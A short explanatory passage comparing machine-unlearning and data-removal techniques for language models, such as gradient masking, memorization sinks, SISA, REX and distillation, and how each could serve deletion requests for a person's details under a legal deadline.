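Filtering the training data can protect only models trained afterward. With gradient masking, a developer can meet a removal request after training, but only if they reserved weights for that subject beforehand. A developer who had done so for virology could delete it within moments, but would have no weights reserved for one pharmacist, and reserving some for every person in the training data is impractical. Memorization sinks don't require the developer to predict what will need removing, but they would mainly stop the model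 from reciting the article.

SISA and replay can exactly remove records that nobody flagged in advance, if the developer prepared for this during training. The developer also has to find every record that mentions the fact to be removed, such as a person's bankruptcy. Exact removal is most realistic when the data was used in fine-tuning and the developer used adapters.

REX and distillation can start from a finished model. REX has been tested on broad hazardous subjects, and moving a single person's details into their own experts would require a much finer separation. Distillation could in principle handle one person's deletion request, but it costs nearly as much as retraining, so a developer would have to collect many requests and process them together. Under a 30-day legal deadline, the developer would probably have to rely on a filter or ordinary unlearning in the meantime.
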